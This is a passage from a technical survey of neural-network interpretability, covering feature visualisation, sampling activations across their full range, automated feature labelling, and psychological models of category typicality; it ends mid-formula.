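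*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (Rose, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) used this approach in two macaques. Each experiment began with 30 random lists of numbers, which a generator turned into 30 images. A monkey viewed the images while electrodes recorded from a site in its visual cortex. A search algorithm then used the firing rates to propose new lists likely to produce higher rates, and the cycle repeated. Rose and colleagues ran over 250 experiments along the ventral stream, the pathway for object recognition, from the early areas V1 and V2 through V4 to inferotemporal cortex.

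They call the resulting images "prototypes", alluding to the theory that an abstract template can summarise a complicated concept. A prototype here represents what one small site in the brain responds to, and need not resemble a typical member of any category. Prototypes for sites in V1 and V2 were often black-and-white contours, while those for inferotemporal sites contained shapes reminiscent of faces, bodies and fruit.

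The experiments also test the argument that datasets lack the best stimulus. Rose and colleagues compared the final images with reference images chosen because they already activated the site strongly. The table gives the share of experiments in which the synthetic images produced significantly higher firing.

| Area | Monkey A | Monkey B |
|---|---|---|
| V1/V2 | 97% | 89% |
| V4 | 79% | 67% |
| Inferotemporal cortex | 61% | 55% |

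Synthesis had its clearest advantage in early areas, where cells respond to simple patterns. In inferotemporal cortex, synthetic images failed to beat well-chosen references in roughly four out of ten experiments. The search may be harder there, since it needed more cycles. However, responses to the references declined as the monkeys saw them repeatedly, which may have helped the synthetic images in the comparison.

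The prototypes were simpler than photographs, as one would expect if they isolate the cause of a response. They scored about 0.16 on a measure of how much information is needed to reconstruct an image, compared with 0.49 for ImageNet photographs. But images that the generator made from shuffled versions of the same lists scored only about 0.22, so much of the difference from photographs may come from the generator. The difference of about 0.06 between real and shuffled prototypes is better evidence about the cells.

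In a separate test, the monkeys looked freely at 5,223 photographs. The places they looked at first resembled the prototypes more than other places did, with an average similarity of about 0.47 versus 0.42. The difference is small, but it suggests that the features that drive these cells matter to the animals' behaviour.

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured how much the generator influences the result. They ran two searches at once for the same site, one with a generator that produces texture-like images and one with a generator that produces realistic objects. For one inferotemporal site, the texture search produced a brown curved surface and the object search produced a bird-like creature on grass. The site responded about equally to both, and the bird's neck contained the same kind of curved edge. A researcher with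 only the object generator might well have labelled the site as selective for birds.

The image regions linked to the response overlapped more when the two images came from the same site than when they came from different sites, but the typical same-site correlation was only 0.13, compared with nearly zero for different sites. Some sites may therefore respond to unrelated things, though Wang and Ponce favour the explanation that the two images share a local feature.

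In V1, the search succeeded in all ten experiments with the texture generator and in none with the object generator. In inferotemporal cortex, it succeeded in 67 of 106 experiments with the texture generator and 65 with the object generator. A failed search with one generator is therefore poor evidence that a cell has no preferred image.

Wang and Ponce then varied the final images from the object generator in many directions. After successful searches, 52% of the directions that affected the response gave a bell-shaped curve, with lower firing on both sides of a peak, and 12% gave a steady rise or fall. After weaker searches, 25% gave a bell shape and 36% a steady rise or fall. This suggests that Bao and colleagues may have found nearly straight lines because their photographs lay on the slope below a cell's peak. If so, optimisation can show where the response stops rising, even when no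 photograph in the dataset reaches that point.

### Whether the image says anything about photographs

The main objection is that an image can maximise a unit's score and still reveal little about how the network handles photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that such an image can reveal nothing about this. Synthetic images differ visibly from photographs throughout the optimisation, and they usually produce much higher activations. A network can therefore contain a component that changes its response to synthetic images but barely affects its response to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues built such networks, whose visualisations showed arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa. In one of them, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

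Someone had to alter these networks deliberately, which Geirhos and colleagues admit will rarely happen in practice. Such tampering matters most for audits, where a company could in principle hide part of a model's behaviour from an inspector who relied on visualisations.

They therefore also examined an unaltered classifier, Inception-V1, the network that Olah and colleagues had visualised. They reasoned that if a synthetic image for a class explains how the network recognises real members of that class, the two should activate similar units as the network processes them. For each layer, they measured the correlation between activations from the synthetic image and from photographs of the same class. They rescaled this correlation so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

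For roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the result was close to 0, meaning that a synthetic cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of flowers or pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference is expected, since a synthetic image leaves out the backgrounds that photographs of a class share, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ. But missing backgrounds hardly explain a similarity near zero in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects. The check covers only visualisations of final-layer units in one network, so hidden units could behave differently.

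Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on what anyone can infer from a function's highest and lowest responses. Suppose a perfect visualisation gives both responses and the inputs that produce them. A user who guesses the midpoint of the two responses for any other input is never wrong by more than half the range. If the user knows only that the function is a neural network, no way of reading the visualisation guarantees a smaller error. Knowing that the response never decreases as the input values rise does not help either.

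A two-pixel image makes the difficulty concrete. Let the pixel values x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let the response be

f(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂, with a between 0 and 1

For every a strictly inside that range, the response is highest at (1, 1), where it equals 1, and lowest at (0, 0), where it equals 0. All these units have identical visualisations, but their response to (1, 0) equals a, which could be almost 0 or almost 1. Even for a function this simple, the extremes don't show which pixel matters. The guarantees hold only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single number. If the user knows that the response changes slowly enough, the visualisation can at least show whether a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

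### Replies to the objection

The theorem is about the worst case, and it shows that some network with the same visualisation would behave differently, but not that trained networks usually do. Experiments in which people try to predict a unit's responses give more direct evidence about the usual case. The theorem's reasoning also counts against a list of top photographs, which does not show how the unit behaves over the rest of its range. Switching to photographs does not remove the danger of manipulation, since Geirhos and colleagues cite work showing that a network can also be altered to change its top dataset examples.

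The two sides also disagree less about practice than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests. Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualisations useful for exploration and recommend combining them with dataset examples and other methods before drawing conclusions. Olah and colleagues had already used photographs to check their reading of the fur unit and wrote that feature visualisation alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding.

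*Feature Accentuation* (2024) addresses the complaint about separate processing by starting from a real photograph instead of noise. The method raises the score while penalising changes to the network's internal activations relative to the original photograph. It compares activations because the network may process two images differently even when their pixels are similar. If the penalty is strong, the image barely changes. At a medium strength, the method exaggerates the details that already contributed to the score, without adding new ones across the image. However, it explains the response to one photograph at a time, so the explanation depends on which photograph is chosen.

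### From one image to a distribution

Recent work goes further by asking for a whole distribution of images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for the distribution q that stays as close as possible to the distribution p of natural images while reaching an average score of at least m:

minimise KL(q‖p) subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m

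The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows when q favours images that are rare in nature. The solution is

q(x) = p(x)·exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and a higher target m requires a larger β. To see why this is the minimum, call this solution q_β. For any other distribution q, KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β·E_q[s(x)] − log Z. The first term can't be negative and the second is at least βm, so the total is lowest when q equals q_β.

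The formula multiplies the natural frequency of each image by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose that nature contained only three kinds of image:

| Score | Natural share (β = 0) | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 42.6% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 31.5% | 13.8% |
| 4 | 1% | 25.9% | 83.7% |

A moderate β gives a mixture of strong and weak examples, and a large one leaves almost only the strongest.

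Ordinary feature visualisation is a special case. Taking logarithms shows that the single most probable image under q maximises s(x) + (1/β)·log p(x). This has the same form as s(x) − λR(x), with the regulariser in place of the term for natural images. A total-variation penalty, for instance, amounts to assuming that smoother images are always more common. Zhou and colleagues argue that the usual method is therefore flawed, because its regulariser describes natural images badly and because it picks the most probable image, which can be very untypical in a space with many dimensions. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 100 tails.

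Dataset search fits the same formula. If a collection of photographs stands in for p, photograph i gets the weight exp(βs(xᵢ)) divided by the sum of these terms over the collection. As β grows, all the weight moves to the highest-scoring photograph. Taking the top k replaces this gradual weighting with a cutoff. Optimisation therefore becomes more like dataset search when its model of natural images improves and when it draws samples instead of seeking a single maximum. Olah and colleagues had already placed the two methods at opposite ends of a scale from no regularisation to real examples. Nguyen and colleagues had described an intermediate method, in which each step moves the image towards a higher score and greater realism, and adds some random noise.

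Zhou and colleagues also criticise the sharp cut-off in dataset search, because most of the images that pass the threshold barely pass it. In the bell-curve example for the top 50 of 200,000 photographs, the threshold is about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the selected images average only 3.7. They add that a small change in the threshold can replace many of the selected samples. This second objection is weaker for a sorted list, because the top 60 always include the top 50.

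To draw samples from q, they use a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, they push the image slightly in the direction that raises the score. They tested this on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, a recent vision network, and adjusted each method to reach about the same activation as the top four photographs. Four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept. The new method averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers a diffusion model through text prompts.

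The new images are clearly easier to interpret than those of the two older methods. But the raters did not score the top photographs, so the study doesn't show an advantage over dataset search. A set of images can also suggest a clear but wrong concept. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

The formula also brings back the problem of the bird and the branch. Suppose that a unit's score depends only on whether an image contains a branch. All images with branches then get the same factor exp(βs), so their relative frequencies don't change. If 60% of natural images with branches include a bird, so will 60% of generated images with branches. A viewer who sees enough samples will notice the bare branches, but so will someone who looks through enough photographs.

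## The case for sampling the whole range of scores

A list of top photographs and an optimised image both show what an axis does at its highest scores. But a unit that peaks on a few images usually responds to thousands of others at moderate strength, and those responses also affect the network's output. A label based on the peak may describe only a small share of what the unit does. If the unit responds to something unrelated at moderate strength, the label also hides that the unit is polysemantic.

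### How much of a unit's effect the top examples cover

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) measured this share in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Oikarinen and Weng set one unit's activation to zero and recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of how wrong its predicted probabilities are) on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They repeated this for every unit. For each one, they sorted the photographs by its activation and added up the sizes of the changes, starting with the highest activation.

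| Photographs counted, starting from the highest activation | Average share of a unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (top 2%) | 10% |
| 5,000 (top 10%) | 31% |
| 25,000 (top half) | 77% |

Each of the top fifteen photographs has almost nine times the effect of an average one, but they are too few to contribute much of the total. Nearly half of the total comes from photographs ranked between the top 10% and the middle. The effect is more concentrated in later layers, where the top 10% account for 39% of the total, compared with 12% in the first layer. These totals ignore whether each change raises or lowers the loss, so they include many tiny shifts that may have no consistent function, and they may overstate the importance of weak responses.

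One unit in the last block of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A name based only on its top photographs, such as "snow sports", would leave out the animals. Another unit responds to birds across most of its range, but to different kinds at different activations, so a name based on its top photographs could be too narrow even though the unit has a single theme.

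### Drawing from every band

Quantile sampling replaces the top k with a spread of items:

1. Collect the items that activate the unit.
2. Sort them by score.
3. Cut the sorted list into ten bands with the same number of items in each.
4. Draw one item at random from each band.

If a unit activates on 1,000 excerpts of text, a top-ten selection shows the ten that activate it most strongly. Quantile sampling shows one excerpt from the strongest hundred, one from the next hundred, and so on down to the weakest hundred. If the 200 strongest excerpts are about dogs and the other 800 are about violins, the top ten are all about dogs, while the quantile sample contains two excerpts about dogs and eight about violins.

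A sample of ten will still miss a meaning about 60% of the time if that meaning appears in 5% of the excerpts, scattered over all ranks. The sample also has only a one in ten chance of including any of the ten strongest excerpts, which may be the clearest.

Bands of equal size also produce many weak examples. If scores fall off exponentially, with many weak items and few strong ones, the lower five bands supply half of the examples but only about 15% of the total activation. The ten strongest excerpts out of 1,000 supply about 6%. A researcher who wants examples to reflect their share of the activation could instead draw each item with a probability proportional to its score.

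### A sorting test for neurons and transcoder features

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows how the choice of examples can change a conclusion about a whole class of units. It compares the ordinary neurons of language models with the features of transcoders, which are separate networks that learn to reproduce a layer's output while using only a few active features at a time. Researchers often prefer these features to neurons because they expect each feature to have a single meaning.

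The comparison uses a sorting test from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary research notes. A language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, sees ten excerpts that activate feature A and ten that activate feature B, then decides whether one more excerpt belongs to A or B. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran 500 trials for each configuration, with excerpts of up to 40 tokens around the point of highest activation. For each feature, the judge saw either the ten strongest excerpts or a quantile sample from ten bands, depending on the version of the test.

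The judge did about as well on neurons as on transcoder features when given the strongest excerpts, but noticeably worse on neurons when given quantile samples, which cover a wider range of scores. Someone who looked only at top examples would have concluded that the two are equally easy to interpret.

Even the quantile samples did not cover a neuron's whole range. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a neuron as active only where it was among the k most active in its layer, with k between 32 and 128. The neurons did worse at higher k, which admits weaker activations. Transcoder features have a narrower range than neurons. In one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B, the features that closely matched a single neuron were active only about a third as often as that neuron. Part of the transcoder's advantage may therefore come from cutting off weak activations rather than from separating meanings.

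The test shows that what is true at the top of a neuron's range may not be true further down. It doesn't directly show which ten excerpts would produce the better label, because it measures how easily a judge can tell two features apart.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at what the wider range contains. One neuron in the same layer responds to "red", to words about transparency, and to "display", "appear" and "redirect". For 50 randomly chosen neurons, they took up to 4,096 of each neuron's strongest activations in a million tokens and grouped them into 16 clusters by which other neurons were active at the same time. Another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then saw excerpts from two of a neuron's clusters and assigned a further excerpt to the correct one 93% of the time.

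So the wider range contains recognisable groups, not just noise. The accuracy alone doesn't prove that the groups are unrelated, since clustering would probably also split the excerpts for a feature with one meaning into distinguishable subjects. But it is hard to think of one meaning that covers both "transparent" and "redirect".

### A label for each band

If a unit does different things at different strengths, a researcher can label each band of activations separately. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, automated this for image networks. Earlier methods used photographs in which people had outlined objects, materials and colours, and looked for the concept whose outlines best overlapped with a unit's highest activations, usually the top 0.5%. La Rosa and colleagues instead used a clustering algorithm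 to divide all of a unit's non-zero activations into five bands, then searched for the combination of three concepts that best matched each band, such as "black OR blue OR sky".

In the last layer of ResNet18, labels often became more specific as activation rose. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Another had unrelated labels in different activation bands, including windmill, closet and amusement park.

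La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% polysemantic over the whole range of activations. An earlier study had found 31% using only the highest activations. The difference supports sampling the whole range, but it doesn't show that the lower activation bands are more mixed than the top one. A unit counted as having a single meaning only if the labels in all five bands were related, so each unit had five chances to fail. If each band independently had a 31% chance of containing something unrelated, 84% of units would fail. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that the judgements were subjective.

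*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) starts with labelled concepts and finds a band of activations for each. For each concept, the method computes the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activations, and assigns the concept the range within a chosen number of standard deviations of that mean. Suppose activations average 4 for one concept and 2 for another, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Within one standard deviation, the ranges are 3.5 to 4.5 and 1.5 to 2.5. Within three, they overlap, and an activation of 3 could belong to either concept. The method needs labelled data, so it can't discover unlabelled concepts.

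A formula can also cover the range without dividing it into bands. Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. One unit's formula begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, where each name stands for the probability that the concept appears in the image. The formula predicts an activation for any photograph, including those that activate the unit only moderately. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced a unit's real activations with predicted ones inside the network, their formulas scored more than three times as high as earlier labels.

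### Sampling in automated labelling

Language models now have so many features that researchers usually have another language model write the labels, using a prompt that includes selected examples. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) compared labels written from top examples only, from random examples across the whole distribution, and from a fixed number of examples in each band. Labels written from random or banded examples scored significantly better than those written from top examples. Since random examples also helped, the benefit seems to come from covering the range rather than from the exact division into bands.

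The scores measure how well a second model can use the label to recognise text that activates the feature, so they depend on the test examples. If these come from the whole range of activations, a label based on the strongest activations is at a disadvantage, because most of the test examples are of a kind that the labelling model was not given. This is a fair test of a label meant to describe when the feature activates at all, but a less fair test of one meant to describe what the feature most strongly represents.

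*DECODE*, the system that takes five examples from each of four bands, uses them to help human experts find out why a label is poor. It covers 16,384 sparse autoencoder features of the language model Gemma-2-9b. The reviewer compares the examples with labels from three language models and accepts a label only if it fits all of the examples. If it doesn't, the reviewer decides whether the labels missed a pattern visible in the examples or the feature has no coherent pattern. Top examples alone could make a feature look well explained when it is coherent at the top and noisy below. The study does not compare banded examples with top ones, so it is evidence of current practice but not of a benefit. Only one of the three labelling models received the banded examples.

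Other recent studies differ in what they show the labelling model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the non-zero activations, which keeps the clearest examples while revealing other meanings. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses only the ten strongest excerpts and calls this number standard.

### Whether weak activations matter

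Those who prefer top examples reply that a weak activation may not mean anything. Under superposition, feature directions can't all be at right angles, so a strong feature also raises the scores of its neighbours. If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.1, an item with 10 units of the first feature and none of the second still scores 1 on the second. A quantile sample would present this item as an example of the second feature. Goldberg and colleagues found that very high scores are the most reliable sign of a concept, which supports this reply.

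La Rosa and colleagues found that in 93% of the units they examined in ResNet18, the lowest band of activations had only a generic label, such as a list of colours. The share fell to 37% in the second-lowest band and to 1% or less in the upper three. Untrained networks produced the same kind of label in every band, so the search for a label probably returns these when there is nothing to find. This is a good reason to leave out the weakest activations, but not to show only the very strongest.

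Another reply is that weak activations have little effect on the output. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a language model's most active neurons in each layer at each token, set the rest to zero, and trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model built from transcoders, even though the transcoders reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately. They conclude that top activations explain most of the computation. But without the trained correction, the reduced version of Gemma 3 4B did poorly, so the correction may have made up for some of what the weak activations normally contribute.

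In this result, "top" refers to the strongest neurons for one token, not the strongest tokens for one neuron. In the layer of Gemma 3 4B discussed above, each of the 10,240 neurons counts as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. If 64 of these 20,480 units remain active at each token, an average unit remains active about 31,000 times in ten million tokens, so its ten strongest excerpts are a tiny fraction of those cases. The experiment therefore supports ignoring activations close to zero, but it suggests that a label should cover a far wider range than the top ten.

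*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) tested the importance of different activation ranges in image networks more directly, by removing one range at a time from the last layer before the classifier. Removing lower ranges changed the network's predictions about as much as removing the highest, which suggests that the network doesn't rely only on the highest activations to recognise concepts. The lower ranges probably contain many more activations than the narrow top range, so a single weak activation may still matter less than a strong one.

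To test whether sampling the whole range is necessary, a researcher could write two labels for each unit from the same number of examples, one using only top examples and the other using examples from all bands. The researcher could then measure, for each band, how well each label predicts activations on new items and how much the output changes when that band's activations are removed. Sampling the whole range would be better if the lower bands had a substantial effect on the output and the label based on top examples failed to predict their activations. If the lower bands had little effect, or if both labels predicted their activations equally well, the top examples would be enough. The researcher should also try replacing the weak activations with their average instead of zero, since a network may depend on their overall level without using the differences between them.

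## Whether a category's prototype lies at its extreme or at its centre

Someone who wants a prototype of a category, and not just a name for an axis, needs highly typical items, meaning ones that people judge to be good members of the category. In an example from *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (Lake, Zaremba and colleagues, 2015), people rate a golden retriever as a more typical dog than a hairless Chihuahua. Using the top-scoring items on an axis as prototypes assumes that typicality keeps rising with the score. If typicality rises and then falls, the top-scoring items are odd members of the category, and a better prototype has a lower score.

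### Central members

Psychologists have usually placed the best members of a category at its centre. In *Family resemblances* (1975), Rosch and Mervis argued that typical members are those that share the most features with the other members, even if no feature belongs to all of them. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality*, a review, places typical items in the central region of their category's cluster. It also reports that people name a sparrow fastest as a bird, but an atypical bird such as a penguin fastest as a penguin.

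There are two common ways to define a prototype under this view. One is the class mean, the average of all the members' representations. Usually no real item lies at the mean, so a researcher who needs something to display takes the nearest item. The other is the medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to all the others. It is always a real item, and a few odd members shift it less than they shift the mean. The medoid also fits the psychological models that Davis (2013) describes, in which typicality depends on similarities among the members.

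A single centre works badly for a category with several distinct clusters. For example, the average of a banana, a grape and a pineapple resembles no fruit. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) allows several centres per class. The researchers describe each training photograph by how much each of the classifier's units contributed to its prediction, fit several bell-shaped clusters to each class, and show the photograph closest to each cluster's mean. This gave separate prototypes for different types of hen and for polar bears in different habitats.

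Some of these central photographs were plainly wrong. One prototype for "tiger cat" showed tigers, because ImageNet contains mislabelled images. Other prototypes showed dogs with tennis balls or white wolves behind fences, so a central item can mix a category with its usual surroundings, just as a top-scoring item can.

### Ideals and caricatures

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1985 that people judge members of some categories by how close they come to an ideal. The ideal diet food has no calories, though the average one has some, so the best member lies at the end of a dimension. Ideals mattered most for categories that people put together for a purpose. For common categories such as birds, closeness to the centre was the better guide to typicality.

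A caricature is a different kind of extreme, one that exaggerates whatever distinguishes a category from its neighbours. Eef Ameel and Gert Storms argued for caricatures on geometrical grounds in 2006, saying that a good member of a category is unlike the members of neighbouring categories. Experiments on learning new concepts suggest that people categorise the caricature relatively well when a concept is closely tied to others, and the central prototype relatively well when the concept stands more or less alone.

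Rosch and Mervis held that the most typical members of a category resemble its other members the most and other categories the least. They expected these two properties to coincide in natural categories of concrete objects, because people tend to form categories that are as easy as possible to tell apart. But this does not establish that the single most typical member is the one least like other categories. Typical birds may be both more central than penguins and less like mammals, even if the bird least like a mammal is not the most typical.

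### Three scoring rules

Psychologists have formal models of each position. Let y be an item's representation, μ the mean of the category, and z₁ to z_n its known members.

- Prototype model: exp(−‖y − μ‖²), which is highest at the mean.
- Exemplar model: Σᵢ exp(−‖y − zᵢ‖²), which is highest where many members lie close together.
- Linear decision-bound model: w·y + b, which increases without limit in the direction of w.

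The first two follow Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, who also weight some dimensions more than others in the distance. The third is an ordinary classifier's logit. Inbar and Golan (2025) note in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments* that it favours extreme members over central ones. Taking the top items along a class axis therefore amounts to using the linear model.

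If a category has five members on a line, at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 14, and all rival categories lie below zero, the choice of prototype can matter a lot. The member at the mean is 5, while the member farthest from the rivals is 14.

| Member | Distance from the mean | Exemplar score | Total distance to the others | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.39 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.74 | 17 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.40 | 16 | 3 |
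| 5 | 0 | 1.02 | 18 | 5 |
| 14 | 9 | 1.00 | 45 | 14 |

The prototype model picks 5, the exemplar model picks 2, the medoid is 3, and the linear model picks 14. The outlier at 14 also pulls the mean up to 5, a member with few close neighbours.

The prototype and linear models are more closely related than the table suggests. Suppose that categories A and B both have central prototypes, and someone asks how much more an item resembles A than B. On a logarithmic scale the answer is

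‖y − μ_B‖² − ‖y − μ_A‖² = 2(μ_A − μ_B)·y + constant

The squared length of y cancels, which leaves a score along the axis from B's mean to A's. The item most similar to A is at A's mean, but the item most clearly in A rather than B is the one furthest along this axis in A's direction. People who agree that categories have central prototypes can therefore still choose different examples, depending on whether they want one that closely resembles A or one that contrasts clearly with B.

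A caricature lies between these two answers. As an illustration, let typicality depend on closeness to A's mean and, with a smaller weight c, on distance from B's mean:

T(y) = −‖y − μ_A‖² + c‖y − μ_B‖², with c between 0 and 1

Setting the gradient to zero gives the best possible member:

y* = μ_A + [c / (1 − c)] (μ_A − μ_B)

When c = 0, the best member is at A's mean, and as c approaches 1 it moves outwards without limit. Suppose the two categories' means are four standard deviations apart. With c = 0.2, the best position is one standard deviation beyond A's mean, and about one member in six lies further out. With c = 0.45, it is about 3.3 standard deviations beyond the mean, which is roughly where the highest of 1,000 members would be. So the most extreme of those 1,000 members would be the best one only if distance from the rival counted nearly half as much as resemblance to the category.

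### How far out the top item lies

An item can have the highest score on an axis and still be at an ordinary distance from the centre. Take 1,000 items from an even cloud in 512 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The highest score on any chosen axis is about 3.2. To get the item's distance from the mean, one has to add the contributions of the other 511 dimensions, each of which adds about 1 to the squared distance:

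√(3.2² + 511) ≈ 22.8

An average item lies √512 ≈ 22.6 from the mean. Distances vary by about 0.7 from item to item, so the top item is farther from the mean than only about 60% of items. Its position on the axis accounts for 2% of its squared distance from the mean, and the line from the mean to the item is about 82° from the axis.

Every item in this cloud is also far from the centre, with the closest of the 1,000 about 20 units from the mean. If the researcher took that item as the medoid, its average distance to the other items would be about 30.4, only 5% less than the 32 for an ordinary item. Every item is also the extreme example of some axis, the one that points from the mean to that item. The geometry of such a cloud therefore gives little reason to call the top item unusual, and not much more reason to call the medoid typical.

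Clouds with fewer dimensions, or with more spread in some directions than in others, behave differently.

| Cloud | Average item's distance from the mean | Top item's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions, even | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 10 dimensions, even | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 512 dimensions, even | 22.6 | 22.8 |
| 512 dimensions, ten times the spread along the axis | 24.7 | 39.5 |

In two dimensions, only one other coordinate contributes to an item's distance from the centre, so the item's score on the axis largely determines that distance. Stretching the axis has a similar effect in many dimensions, because the score on that axis can then outweigh the other coordinates.

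Representations of real images are probably closer to the stretched case. Yao and colleagues found that 25 components captured most of the variance in an AlexNet layer with thousands of dimensions. Their photographs were of all kinds, though, so the cloud for a single category may have a different shape. The top items on a leading principal component should be further from the centre than those on an arbitrary axis, because the spread is greatest along a leading component.

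Human attention can have the same effect as stretching a dimension. If people give one dimension 100 times the weight of the others when they compare squared distances, this is equivalent to stretching it tenfold. For example, people would notice the size of an orange-sized grape even if it were ordinary in hundreds of other respects.

### The husky score and its rivals

These calculations assume that every item belongs to the category, but a search through a whole dataset can return items that don't, as shown by the dogsled photograph that scored highest on the "Siberian husky" logit. That result is unsurprising under the linear model, where the score keeps rising along the axis and extra dogs can push a photograph above any portrait of a single husky.

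The top photograph isn't necessarily a caricature, because a raw logit does not subtract the scores of rival classes. Bykov and colleagues took 100 high-scoring photographs for each class, one from each block of the dataset, and measured how strongly they activated the logits of other classes. The husky and Alaskan malamute logits responded in nearly the same proportions to both sets of photographs. Photographs selected for "husky" thus tended to score high for "malamute" too, whereas a caricature of a husky should look as little like a malamute as possible. The zebra and lionfish logits also responded strongly to each other's top photographs, apparently because both animals have black and white stripes.

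Converting the logits into probabilities makes the result depend on the competing classes too. Suppose one photograph scores 20 for "husky" and 22 for "dogsled", while another scores 14 for "husky" and 10 for "malamute". The first has the higher husky score. But if all other classes have negligible probability, its probability of being a husky is 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, while the second photograph's is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. A researcher who has labels can also restrict the search to photographs labelled "husky", which would exclude the dogsled.

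### Typicality ratings for household objects

Lake and colleagues tested whether a classifier's scores follow human typicality ratings. They chose eight ImageNet categories and found 16 new photographs for each, as varied as possible but always showing one large, unobstructed object. Thirty people rated from 1 to 7 how well each photograph fitted their idea of the category. Lake and colleagues then ranked the photographs by the scores of three classifiers and of a simpler system based on hand-designed image features.

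The table gives rank correlations between human and machine scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The machine scores are the probabilities for the correct class.

| Category | OverFeat | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | Hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Bathtub | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Coffee mug | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
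| Envelope | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Pillow | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Soap dispenser | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Table lamp | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Teapot | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

Raw logits did about equally well, with averages of 0.65, 0.67 and 0.69. When Lake and colleagues split the human raters into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at 0.92, so the networks did well but fell clearly short of human agreement. Their result is more impressive because they weren't trained on typicality.

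Two of OverFeat's mismatches with people's judgements support the view that people judge some categories by an extreme, such as perfect yellowness, though not the extreme of the network's class axis. People preferred clean yellow bananas, while OverFeat scored a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as high as those. People also favoured plain white envelopes more strongly than OverFeat's scores did. For pillows, people preferred rectangular bed pillows, but OverFeat scored decorative ones higher, perhaps because ImageNet's training photographs contain few bed pillows.

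Lake and colleagues also tried a central prototype. They averaged the representations of the 1,300 training photographs in each category and ranked the new photographs by their cosine with that average. In the top layer, OverFeat and AlexNet again reached an average correlation of 0.67. This doesn't show that the centre and the extreme predict typicality equally well, because the cosine measures only the angle between an item and the average. An item at twice the mean gets the same perfect score as an item exactly at the mean, so the test doesn't penalise an item for going too far along the axis through the class average.

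The sample is also too small to reveal much about real extremes. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 items lies on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The study shows that typicality tends to rise with the score over the ordinary range. This gives some support to using high-scoring examples as prototypes, but the study cannot show whether typicality keeps rising up to the highest scores in a dataset of 50,000 photographs.

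### Comparing the models directly

Inbar and Golan compared the three category models on the same human judgements. These came from an earlier experiment in which about 30 people saw five photographs of one category and picked the most and the least typical. Inbar and Golan kept the 785 categories in which all five photographs clearly belonged. They took representations from five vision transformers, each trained on a different task, and reduced them to 500 dimensions. They then fitted a prototype, an exemplar and a linear decision-bound model to each transformer's representations, giving 15 combinations.

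Each model gives every photograph a score s. The predicted probability that people pick photograph i as most typical and photograph j as least typical is

P(i, j) = exp(sᵢ − sⱼ) / Σ exp(s_k − s_l)

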